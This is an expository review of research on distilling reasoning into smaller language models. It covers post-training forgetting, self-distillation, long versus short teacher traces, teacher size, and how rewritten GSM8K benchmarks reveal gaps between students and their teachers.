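*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports this in newer models. Some models trained on reasoning about code answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of the letter, or put the answer inside Python code, so their scores made it look as if they had forgotten a great deal. Harmon and colleagues compared models with their earlier versions question by question and found that distillation need not cause much forgetting. Students of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model,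 forgot little outside questions about culture and general knowledge, and improved at mathematics and logic. Larger models usually forgot less, which gives the capacity explanation some support, but models with more varied training data also forgot less.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also finds that a student's ability matters. Strong students learned procedures that worked in other subjects, while weak ones mainly copied the traces' wordiness. Scores in other subjects often fell at first and recovered with longer training, so stopping early can exaggerate the loss. Fu's students trained for two or three passes through the data, and their chain-of-thought scores on BIG-Bench Hard never recovered.

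The clearest evidence that capacity is not the whole explanation comes from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025). They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned from a larger Qwen model's correct traces. The other wrote its own solutions and was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

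| Qwen3-14B | Mathematics (%) | Tasks needing little reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| Teacher's traces | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| Own solutions, with rewards | 53.8 | 53.2 |

Each score is an average over four tests. The second group covers skills such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. Both copies had the same capacity, and the one that learned more mathematics also improved on the other tests, so there was enough capacity for both, at least in a model of this size.

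The damage to general ability also depends on the training settings. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a lower learning rate, which makes each update to the model smaller, greatly reduces it.

### Another model's way of reasoning

The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to whether a model trains on its own text or another model's. Training on its own text protects its other abilities, with or without rewards. One possible reason is that a student trained on another model's text has to reason in an unfamiliar style that it handles badly.

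De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested this by varying who wrote the training answers while keeping the content the same. They started with answers by GPT-4.1 that expressed a particular attitude, such as concern for animal welfare. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, then rewrote those answers, and the student trained on the result. The student kept more of its score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, when it had rewritten the answers itself. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the score, while those by a larger Qwen model did about as little harm as the student's own. The effect apparently depended on how closely the text resembled the student's own writing, and little on how strong the writer was.

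De la Fuente and Conmy also restored the lost GPQA score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned an outlook on life from text by Claude. They trained it on answers that Qwen itself had written to ordinary, unrelated instructions. Claude's answers to the same instructions didn't restore the score. Qwen's answers can hardly have retaught the model graduate-level science, so the ability must have survived. But the retraining also removed some of the outlook that the model had learned from Claude. Mixing in Qwen's answers from the start preserved both the score and the outlook.

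*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics, in 9-billion-parameter models that had lost accuracy after additional training on other material. The remedy included responses to general chat prompts. These responses had the form of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics, and they recovered enough of the accuracy for the paper to conclude that the additional training had suppressed the models' reasoning without erasing it.

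Training on a teacher's solutions can make a student worse at the subject being taught if the teacher's style is unfamiliar. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. The student's score on OJBench, a set of competition programming problems, fell from 18.75% to 8.73%. They then had the two models write each solution together, with the student supplying connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see" and the teacher supplying the code and the steps that solve the problem. After training on these joint solutions, the student scored 25.43%.

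The teacher and student were the same in both runs, so the student's size can't explain the difference. The evidence for FlanT5 is less direct. One would expect a change of style to cause a sudden collapse early in training, but FlanT5 started as a much weaker reasoner than Qwen and may have had less reasoning ability to recover.

### Confident solutions and lost doubt

Correct traces can harm a student model even when it wrote them itself. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student. As the teacher, the model sees extra information, such as a correct solution.

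The model was a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. On 100 mathematics problems that were hard for it, it averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 words of doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", per response. With a full solution in the prompt, it used 1,873 tokens and 8.8 of these words, and its accuracy rose from 30% to 98%, as one would expect.

Kim and colleagues then collected 800 correct responses of each kind and trained a copy of the model on each set. Neither copy saw any solutions in the tests, which consist of competition mathematics problems.

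| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Responses written without a solution | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Responses written with a solution | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Limited capacity can't explain this, since the model had written all 800 responses itself and had scored 54.79% at the same size. Kim and colleagues think it learned to sound as sure as a model that has seen the solution, so when it had no solution to work from, it committed to an answer too early and stopped checking for mistakes.

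The two sets also differ in length, about 12,000 tokens against 2,000, so the model may just have learned to reason too briefly. To test doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues penalised the model for using ten words that express doubt during reinforcement learning. Accuracy was lower than with the same training without the penalty, though the drop was smaller than with self-distillation. This is decent evidence that expressing doubt helps, but the responses got shorter here too, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length.

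The damage also appeared in on-policy self-distillation, where the student writes the responses itself, and the AIME 2024 score fell by about 40%. So training a model on its own text isn't enough to protect it if the teacher's scores push it towards unjustified confidence. The loss was smaller when the teacher saw only the final write-up of the solution, without the long reasoning before it.

Self-distillation can preserve a model's reasoning style when the training data contain only final answers. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on such data cut the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, from 31.2% to 23.5% on a medical task and made its responses much shorter. With self-distillation, the model adapted to the task and kept its style of reasoning.

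The variety of training problems also affects the outcome. Kim and colleagues found that self-distillation with up to 128 training problems quickly raised scores on those problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. On unfamiliar competition problems, scores fell most for the models trained on the fewest problems. Short, confident solutions seem to work well when the test resembles the training problems.

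A loss of expressed doubt probably explains little of the change in FlanT5's performance. In Fu's study, GPT-3.5 wrote its solutions without seeing the answers, and FlanT5 did not produce long, self-critical reasoning before distillation. The finding matters more for recent student models, many of which do reason this way before they are distilled.

### What a GSM8K score hides

For Fu's largest student, the retention ratio on GSM8K rose from 26% before distillation to 43% after. On BIG-Bench Hard it fell from 84% to 35% with answers only, and from 57% to 0% with a chain of thought. The student had moved closer to its teacher in arithmetic but could no longer produce a usable chain of thought on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a loss that GSM8K results alone would not show.

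GSM8K may also be too easy to reveal damage to recent students. The model Kim and colleagues trained on overconfident solutions lost 63% of its score on AIME 2024, but only 29% on the easier MATH500. GSM8K is easier still, so a student that has stopped checking its work could do well there because the problems seldom require checking.

A low score on another test can mislead in the other direction, because the student may have stopped using an ability rather than lost it. For FlanT5, researchers could help settle this with little compute by briefly training the distilled student on its own earlier answers to unrelated questions and then repeating BIG-Bench Hard. If most of the score came back, the student had kept the ability and changed only its way of answering. If the score stayed near zero, the capacity explanation would look much stronger.

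## Students taught by stronger teachers with longer reasoning

PaLM and GPT-3.5 solved GSM8K problems in a few lines. Since late 2024, developers have trained models that write thousands of tokens before answering, including false starts and checks, and these models solve much harder problems. Researchers disagree about how much a small student can learn from them as teachers. The answer depends a good deal on the test and on what the student is compared with.

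### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six students. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a training set of about 800,000 samples. Roughly 600,000 contained worked reasoning, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. The students were existing Qwen and Llama models. DeepSeek used only supervised training, in which the students learned to reproduce the text, and did no reinforcement learning afterwards.

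The table gives the main scores. AIME 2024 has 30 hard problems from an American school competition, MATH-500 has easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond has the science questions mentioned earlier, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
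| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student's retention ratio is 86% on MATH-500 and 36% on AIME, while the 32-billion-parameter student's ratios are 97% and 91%. An easy test therefore makes a small student look much closer to its teacher than a hard test does. DeepSeek did not report the students' scores on GSM8K, which is easier than either benchmark. Those scores would probably have shown very little, since four of the six students were already within 5 points of R1 on MATH-500.

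DeepSeek compared the students with models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini but left out the scores of the same Qwen and Llama models before distillation, so readers can't calculate from the paper how much of the gap distillation closed. In an experiment that comes close to a controlled comparison, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for a long period with reinforcement learning and no teacher. It reached 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the student of the same size trained on R1's traces.

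### Long traces and small students

A much smaller experiment suggests that such traces can be a poor choice for training a small student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to problems from MATH, the source of MATH-500. The students, all already trained to follow instructions, were six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion.

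QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, generated the long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, generated the short ones. One sample problem is to find the sum of the positive odd divisors of 60. The short trace factors 60 into 2² × 3 × 5, leaves out the 2s, lists 1, 3, 5 and 15, and adds them to get 24. The long trace lists all twelve divisors, picks out the odd ones and also gets 24. It then computes the sum a second way, as (1 + 3) × (1 + 5), and confirms that the results agree.

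To keep the comparison fair, Li and colleagues trained only on the 5,383 problems that both teachers had solved. The next table gives each student's scores after training on short and on long traces. This version of OlympiadBench has 675 olympiad problems.

| Student | GSM8K, short → long (%) | MATH, short → long (%) | OlympiadBench, short → long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 45.3 → 39.5 | 31.5 → 23.0 | 5.9 → 4.0 |
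| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 71.7 → 63.8 | 52.3 → 41.6 | 19.4 → 12.3 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 82.0 → 80.0 | 61.0 → 56.2 | 26.4 → 24.4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 85.7 → 86.2 | 67.8 → 68.2 | 35.7 → 36.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 92.5 → 93.3 | 76.2 → 78.3 | 40.9 → 44.4 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 94.3 → 94.9 | 82.3 → 84.8 | 47.3 → 60.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 49.2 → 42.3 | 33.4 → 28.6 | 7.4 → 5.5 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 77.5 → 75.1 | 50.9 → 48.7 | 18.7 → 17.6 |
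| Llama, 8 billion | 75.5 → 81.4 | 44.6 → 50.0 | 14.8 → 17.3 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 91.2 → 92.7 | 74.9 → 75.3 | 39.7 → 41.3 |

Every student with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces on all three tests, and every larger one did better with long traces. On GSM8K, the three smallest students scored 6 to 8 points lower with long traces than with short ones, well outside the margin of error of about 4 points if the two results are treated as independent. The 3-billion-parameter students scored about 2 points lower on GSM8K, which could be chance, but the Qwen student's loss of nearly 5 points on MATH is too large to be chance given that test's 5,000 problems.

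The students trained on long traces may have written too much. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 3,385 tokens per response after training on long traces and 576 after training on short ones. Li and colleagues describe one example in which the student kept repeating the same reasoning and never stopped.

To see which words the training had changed, they also checked how highly the untrained student would have ranked each of the trained student's tokens at the same point in the text. The tokens that had moved up most were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". This is consistent with the student having mainly learned to sound like the teacher, which a training loss that weights every token equally allows. It is weaker evidence about what the student failed to learn, because a student that had also learned the teacher's method would show the same change in wording.

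Prior knowledge of the subject also mattered. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics lost far less from long traces than the general model of the same size. This helps reconcile the result with DeepSeek's, whose smallest student scored 83.9% on MATH-500. That student also started from a maths-specialised Qwen model, and it trained on about 150 times as many samples. The finding therefore applies to general small models trained on a few thousand long traces, and DeepSeek's result makes a fixed limit on models of that size unlikely.

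### Large and small teachers

In a second comparison, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-3B both wrote solutions in the ordinary short style. The evidence that small students learn better from the small teacher is weaker here. Li and colleagues judged the students by their average score on five tests: the three in the table, AIME 2024, and AMC 2023, an easier school competition. The tests count equally, but AIME has only 30 problems and AMC only 40, so one AIME problem moves the average by 0.67 points and one AMC problem by 0.5.

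The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 3.5 points lower with the large teacher, and five AMC problems account for 2.5 of those points. The 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 0.8 points lower, slightly more than one AIME problem adds to the average. Both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large teacher. Results were also mixed with Gemma and Llama teachers, but there the two smallest students always averaged lower with the larger teacher, mostly by less than 2 points.

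The choice of test can reverse the result. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored 71.2% with the large teacher and 74.1% with the small one. But its average was 1.6 points higher with the large teacher, because it solved three more AMC problems and one more AIME problem. GSM8K is the more reliable measure here because it has 1,319 problems, but it is a poor test of hard mathematics, which is the reason for wanting a strong teacher.

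Larger students benefit more clearly from a strong teacher. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 87.8% on GSM8K with the large teacher and 84.1% with the small one. On OlympiadBench, it scored 38.8% with the large teacher and 29.0% with the small one.

### Mixing the two kinds of trace

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose mixing one part long traces with four parts short ones. With this mixture, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short traces alone and 40.3 for long ones. It scored 64.7% on MATH, up from 61.0% with short traces. Its responses averaged 1,249 tokens, and it still sometimes tried alternatives, as the teacher does. Mixing large-teacher and small-teacher traces in the same proportion gave an average of 45.8.

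However, Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the mixed runs in the published code also used different training settings. An ordinary run updated the student after every 2 examples, and a mixed run after every 20. With $N$ examples and two passes through the data, the numbers of updates are

$$\frac{N}{2}\times 2 = N \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{N}{20}\times 2 = \frac{N}{10}$$

so the mixed runs changed the student a tenth as many times. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter student the same settings throughout, traces from the large teacher alone did as well as the mixture or better on MATH-500. Mixing may still help a 3-billion-parameter student, which they didn't retest, but the original gain can't be credited to it. The comparison of long and short traces escapes this objection because both runs used the same settings.

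### The student before distillation

Making fewer updates could help only if the updates were doing harm, and on these mathematics tests they mostly were. Kajitsuka and colleagues reran Li's experiments with the missing baseline, the student before distillation, and found that distillation made most Qwen students worse at mathematics. The better kind of trace was therefore usually the one that harmed performance less.

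On a counting task from BIG-Bench Hard, the collection on which the FlanT5 students collapsed, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 82% of the test questions before distillation. It solved 53% after training on short traces and 40% after training on long ones. Short traces led to a score 13 points higher than long ones, but both kinds of training made the student much worse at counting.

Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which students still had room to improve, namely the 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks where teachers beat students by more than 30 points on average. Their students were Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They also included every problem that each teacher had solved in that teacher's training data. Li's filter had kept only problems that both teachers solved, which removes the hardest problems that a strong teacher can solve.

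The filter alone changed which teacher looked better. The table gives the average over all 15 tasks and four student sizes.

| Training data | 14B teacher (%) | 72B teacher (%) | Short traces (%) | Long traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only problems both teachers solved | 65.7 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 66.1 |
| All problems each teacher solved | 67.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

These differences are small, but the effect is large on Dyck Languages, a task in which the model must supply the missing closing brackets in a sequence. The 72-billion-parameter teacher produced 90 correct training examples, and the 14-billion-parameter teacher produced 49. In a single run, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 49% when trained on the larger teacher's examples and 14% when trained on the smaller teacher's. When both sets contained only the 44 problems that both teachers solved, the student scored 12% with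 each. So most of the larger teacher's advantage came from having more examples, and its explanations were apparently no better for the student.

The harm from long traces largely disappeared in this setting. Even the 0.5-billion-parameter student averaged 49.1% with long traces and 46.9% with short ones, a difference within the margin of error. Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for tasks where a weaker teacher or one with shorter traces produced better students at the smallest sizes, but not at larger ones. For trace length, they found this pattern in only 2 of the 10 tasks where distillation reliably helped.

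For teacher size, the same pattern appeared in 8 of 11 tasks. Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the effect "does not consistently dominate" and recommend the stronger teacher when the two differ a lot in performance. That advice fits Dyck Languages, but the 8 of 11 result supports Li and colleagues' finding more than the conclusion suggests. Some of the eight may be noise, because each task had only about 100 test questions and most results come from one run. A repeat with three random starts found no robust pattern, but it covered four tasks that hadn't shown the pattern originally.

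Long traces hurt small general models on competition mathematics, in which the models had already been trained extensively, but did no measurable harm on unfamiliar tasks with short solutions. The two papers therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Neither tests cases in between, such as a small model learning a new subject that needs long solutions.

### Letting the student finish the teacher's solution

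All these comparisons require training a student first. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, propose prefix recovery, a test that researchers can run before training. They show the student the first part of a correct teacher trace and measure how often it reaches the right answer from there. On the GSM8K problem about Beth's cookies, for example, the student might get the step "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" and have to work out the remaining two steps.

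They cut each trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its tokens and let the student finish it four times from each point. Prefix recovery is the share of the 12 attempts that succeed:

$$R_s(y) = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{f}\sum_{k=1}^{4} V_{f,k}$$

Here $y$ is the trace, $s$ the student and $f$ the fraction shown, and $V_{f,k}$ is 1 if attempt $k$ ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. A student that succeeds once from the first cut, twice from the second and all four times from the third has a recovery of 7/12, or 58%.

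They applied this to three Qwen3 models and 1,000 correct traces. Half the traces were "fragile", meaning the smallest model had a low chance of success on them, and half were "robust".

| Student before distillation | All traces (%) | Fragile (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 71.0 | 48.0 | 94.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 85.5 | 72.5 | 98.4 |
| 4 billion | 91.9 | 84.8 | 99.1 |

For the smallest model, the gap between robust and fragile traces was 66 points with a quarter of the trace shown and 23 points with three quarters shown. The model could often finish a solution from a late point when it couldn't have finished it from an early one. This tests multi-step reasoning more directly than a final score does, and it supports the idea that a correct trace can be too hard for the student it is meant to teach.

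In this test, the student always saw at least part of the trace, so it is unclear how much the trace helped. The test also counted a correct final answer as a success even if the student ignored the steps it was given or wrote invalid ones. The robust traces started at 94%, which left them almost no room to improve, so the gap between the two groups was bound to narrow as the models got better.

Li, Guo and colleagues then distilled the models on GSM8K problems, each from a teacher one size up, by matching the teacher's token probabilities with the reverse KL. On 581 OlympiadBench problems, the 0.6-billion-parameter student's score rose from 21.2% to 25.5%, and the 1.7-billion-parameter student's from 36.8% to 39.4%. The 4-billion-parameter student stayed at 48.0%, and the 8-billion-parameter student fell by a point. The students that had the most trouble finishing traces gained the most.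 But the largest gain is only 25 problems from one run, and the two larger students were trained with a method that adjusts far fewer parameters, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

They offer an explanation in terms of the two training signals. Ordinary training pushes the student towards the one token in the trace, while the reverse KL pushes it towards the teacher's whole range of likely tokens. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two pushes, their conflict is

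$$C = \frac{1-\cos\theta}{2}$$

which is 0 when they agree and 1 when they are opposite. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, conflict was higher on traces that the smallest student found hard to finish, with a correlation of −0.52 between conflict and recovery. For the 4-billion-parameter student the correlation was only −0.08. This makes it plausible that a small student needs to see the teacher's alternatives at difficult points, although a correlation can't establish that.

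### Shorter solutions and the student's weights

If long traces are hard for small students, a teacher that writes shorter ones might teach as well or better. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, shortened solutions gradually by blending the weights of a reasoning model, $\theta_R$, with those of an ordinary model that answers briefly, $\theta_I$:

$$\theta_T(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R + \lambda\,\theta_I$$

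Each teacher is a blend of two models, and $\lambda$ sets the mix. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the teacher writes less, and at some point it abruptly stops producing long reasoning before its answer. Three pairs of models were blended this way to teach three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. For each pair, the students trained on the same set of MATH problems at every value of $\lambda$. Each set had between about 1,000 and 2,300 problems, all of which every version of the teacher had solved.

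The students trained by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. In these runs the correction to each weight matrix had 16 directions. Between 5 and 8 of them turned out to be common to students whose teachers still wrote monologues, and mostly absent from the others. Removing those directions from a student trained on long solutions requires no retraining. If $\Delta W$ is the learned correction and the columns of $V$ are the shared directions, the edited correction is

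$$\Delta W' = (I - VV^{\top})\,\Delta W$$

The table gives averages over the nine combinations of teachers and students. Both tests used 200 problems.

| Student | GSM8K (%) | Tokens per GSM8K response | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long solutions | 34.2 | 3,596 | 13.9 |
| Long solutions, shared directions removed | 47.6 | 353 | 24.7 |
| Short solutions | 48.5 | 411 | 24.3 |
| No distillation | – | – | 26.9 |

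Students this small clearly learned better from short solutions than from long ones, and removing the shared directions closed nearly all of the gap. It also removed at least 90% of words such as "wait" and "recheck". The students had evidently picked up a habit of long monologue that lowered their accuracy. Much of the loss came from unfinished responses, because on MATH-500 the students trained on long solutions finished only 37% of their responses before reaching the length limit. Among finished responses, they were more accurate than students trained on short solutions in eight of the nine combinations, though the problems they finished tended to be easier.

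It is less certain that the removed directions store "thinking" in particular. For two of the three pairs of teachers, the edited students behaved much like students that had never been distilled, so the edit may have undone most of the training. Removing random directions from the correction often worked nearly as well. When Kim, Jung and colleagues added the shared directions at double strength to students trained on short solutions, the hesitant words came back, but the students rarely finished an answer. The directions therefore carried the style of long reasoning but apparently little of what makes it useful.

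The last row matters most for judging the distillation. Students trained on either long or short solutions averaged lower on MATH-500 than untrained students, as Kajitsuka and colleagues also found for mathematics. Both this experiment and Li's took the short solutions from a different model than the long ones, so they can't separate the effect of length from that of style. The fairest test would train one student on full traces and another on the same traces with the detours cut.

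The response length allowed at test time can also affect how students compare. Kajitsuka and colleagues capped their BIG-Bench Hard students' responses at various lengths. With a 512-token limit, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 81.0% when trained on short traces and 78.7% when trained on long ones. With a 4,000-token limit, the gap narrowed to 83.1% versus 82.6%. The smallest student did slightly better with long traces at every limit.

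### Where GSM8K stops separating students

GSM8K is still a good test for the smallest students. The table shows how much each step up in size added to the scores of the Qwen students that Li, Yue and colleagues trained on long traces.

| Step in student size | GSM8K (points) | OlympiadBench (points) | AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 billion | +24.3 | +8.3 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 to 3 billion | +16.2 | +12.1 | +3.3 |
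| 3 to 7 billion | +6.2 | +12.2 | +10.0 |
| 7 to 14 billion | +7.1 | +7.8 | +6.7 |
| 14 to 32 billion | +1.6 | +16.0 | +20.0 |

AIME doesn't separate the two smallest students because neither solved any problems, but their GSM8K scores differ by 24 points. Between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students, GSM8K scores barely differ, while the AIME score doubles from 20% to 40%. The larger student scored 94.9% on GSM8K, which left little room for improvement.

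The same ceiling hides the effect of the teaching material. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter student answered 8 more of the 1,319 questions correctly when trained on long traces than on short ones, which is well within the margin of error. On OlympiadBench, it answered 89 more of the 675 questions correctly with long traces.

Two sets of training traces can give a student similar scores on GSM8K but very different scores on harder tests, even when the student is well short of the GSM8K ceiling. Li, Yue and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student on long traces from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. It scored 81.2% on GSM8K, compared with 82.0% after training on short traces from Qwen. The gap was much larger on MATH (50.7% compared with 61.0%) and OlympiadBench (15.7% compared with 26.4%). GSM8K was evidently too easy to reveal the damage. Rewriting GSM8K problems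 can make the test more demanding without making the mathematics harder.

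## GSM8K problems rewritten: how far students' scores fall

Several research groups have rewritten GSM8K problems to test whether students have learned a method for solving word problems or mostly what GSM8K solutions look like. Changes to the names, numbers or wording should hardly affect students that have learned a method, while the others are more likely to fail.

In one of the test problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day. Here are three ways to rewrite it:

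1. Change the numbers. The ducks lay 20 eggs, Janet eats five, bakes with six and charges 3 dollars. The operations are the same, and the answer is (20 − 5 − 6) × 3 = 27.
2. Add something irrelevant. Janet also feeds two eggs to her parrot, but a neighbour gives her two eggs to replace them. The answer is still 18.
3. Add a step. Janet also uses two eggs a day for a hair mask. The answer is (16 − 3 − 4 − 2) × 2 = 14.

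Even a student that sets up every problem correctly would be expected to score somewhat lower on the rewritten problems. If it gets each operation right 90% of the time, it solves the original problem, which has three operations, with probability 0.9³, or 73%. The version with the hair mask has four operations, so the probability falls to 66%, a relative drop of about a tenth due to arithmetic slips alone. Larger numbers would have a similar effect. The irrelevant sentence is a cleaner test because a student that ignores it has nothing extra to calculate.

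### Eight variations of every problem

The rewrites of Janet's problem come from *GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for which GPT-4 wrote eight variations of each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, 10,552 in all. Human annotators checked them and corrected about 19%. Besides the three changes above, the variations add digits to the numbers (1,600 eggs), turn whole numbers into fractions or decimals, reword the problem, or reverse it by giving Janet's earnings and asking for the price of an egg. The eighth leaves out a necessary fact, such as how many eggs the ducks lay, and the right response is to point out that it is missing.

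The 25 models tested included MetaMath, a version of Meta's LLaMA-2 trained on 395,000 examples derived from GSM8K and the harder MATH collection. GPT-3.5-Turbo generated those examples, so MetaMath counts as a distilled student. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also tested, so student and teacher can be compared directly. Other mathematics models are harder to classify. The 7-billion-parameter version of Abel, for example, lost 38% of its score, but its developers had not released its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had a teacher.

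The last column of the table is the share of variations a model solved among those whose original problem it had solved. It can be calculated from the published figures.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM-Plus (%) | Relative drop (%) | Variations solved if original solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.25 | 85.58 | 8 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (teacher) | 73.62 | 61.19 | 17 | 70 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 13.42 | 8.12 | 39 | 30 |
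| MetaMath-7B (student) | 66.72 | 44.35 | 34 | 57 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 56.71 | 40.04 | 29 | 57 |
| MetaMath-70B (student) | 82.11 | 59.37 | 28 | 64 |

MetaMath-7B lost 34% of its score when the problems were rewritten, while GPT-4 lost only 8%. LLaMA-2-7B, the same model before distillation, lost 39%, so distillation does not explain why MetaMath-7B lost more than GPT-4. Distillation multiplied the model's scores on both the original and the rewritten problems by about five, and made it nearly twice as likely to solve a variation of a problem it could already solve. The model therefore learned something that carries over to changed problems.

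It learned less than its GSM8K score suggests, though. The retention ratios on the two tests are

$$\frac{66.72}{73.62} \approx 91\% \qquad\qquad \frac{44.35}{61.19} \approx 72\%$$

and the gap closed, with LLaMA-2-7B as the starting point, falls from 89% to 68%. The largest student is an even clearer case. MetaMath-70B beat its teacher on GSM8K by 8.5 points and came out 1.8 points behind it on GSM-Plus. Anyone looking only at GSM8K would conclude that the student had overtaken the teacher.

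Some of the drop may come from the problems with a missing fact. A student trained on solvable problems will probably give a number every time, which is a failure to check whether the problem can be solved and has little to do with multi-step reasoning. If MetaMath-7B failed every one of these, its average on the other seven variations would be 44.35 × 8/7, or 50.7%, still 16 points below its GSM8K score. The other variations can't be much harder, at least for people, because the human solvers scored 96.77% on the originals and 98.75% on GSM-Plus.

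The size of the drop also depends on the starting model. Mistral-7B, trained on the same MetaMath data as LLaMA-2-7B, fell from 77.79% to 56.25%, a relative drop of 28%, compared with 34% for LLaMA-2-7B. The two models are the same size, so part of LLaMA-2-7B's drop is due to the model rather than the training data.

### Templates, and the claim that models only match patterns

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, drew a much stronger conclusion from a similar experiment at Apple. They turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and set conditions to keep the answers sensible (for instance, that a division must give a whole number). They filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 versions of the 100-problem set, and tested 25 models on all of them.

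Scores varied across the sets of rewritten problems. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range on the rewritten ones. Changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing the names, which made little difference.

Some of the rewritten problems also had added conditions. In one template, a 60-minute phone call costs 0.6 dollars a minute for the first 10 minutes and 0.5 after that, for a total of 31 dollars. A harder version lowers the price again to 0.3 after 25 minutes, which brings the total to 24 dollars. The hardest also takes 25% off any bill above 10 dollars, so the caller pays 18. Accuracy fell with each added condition, and the second usually lowered it more than the first.

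Adding irrelevant remarks to the problems caused the largest drops. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Their size doesn't affect the count, so he has 190. Both o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by over 65% on problems of this kind. Llama3-8B did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant remark.

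Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models try to reproduce solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. If so, distillation would give the student more steps to reproduce. But they didn't compare students with their teachers, and the evidence for their claim is uneven.

### What the statistics support

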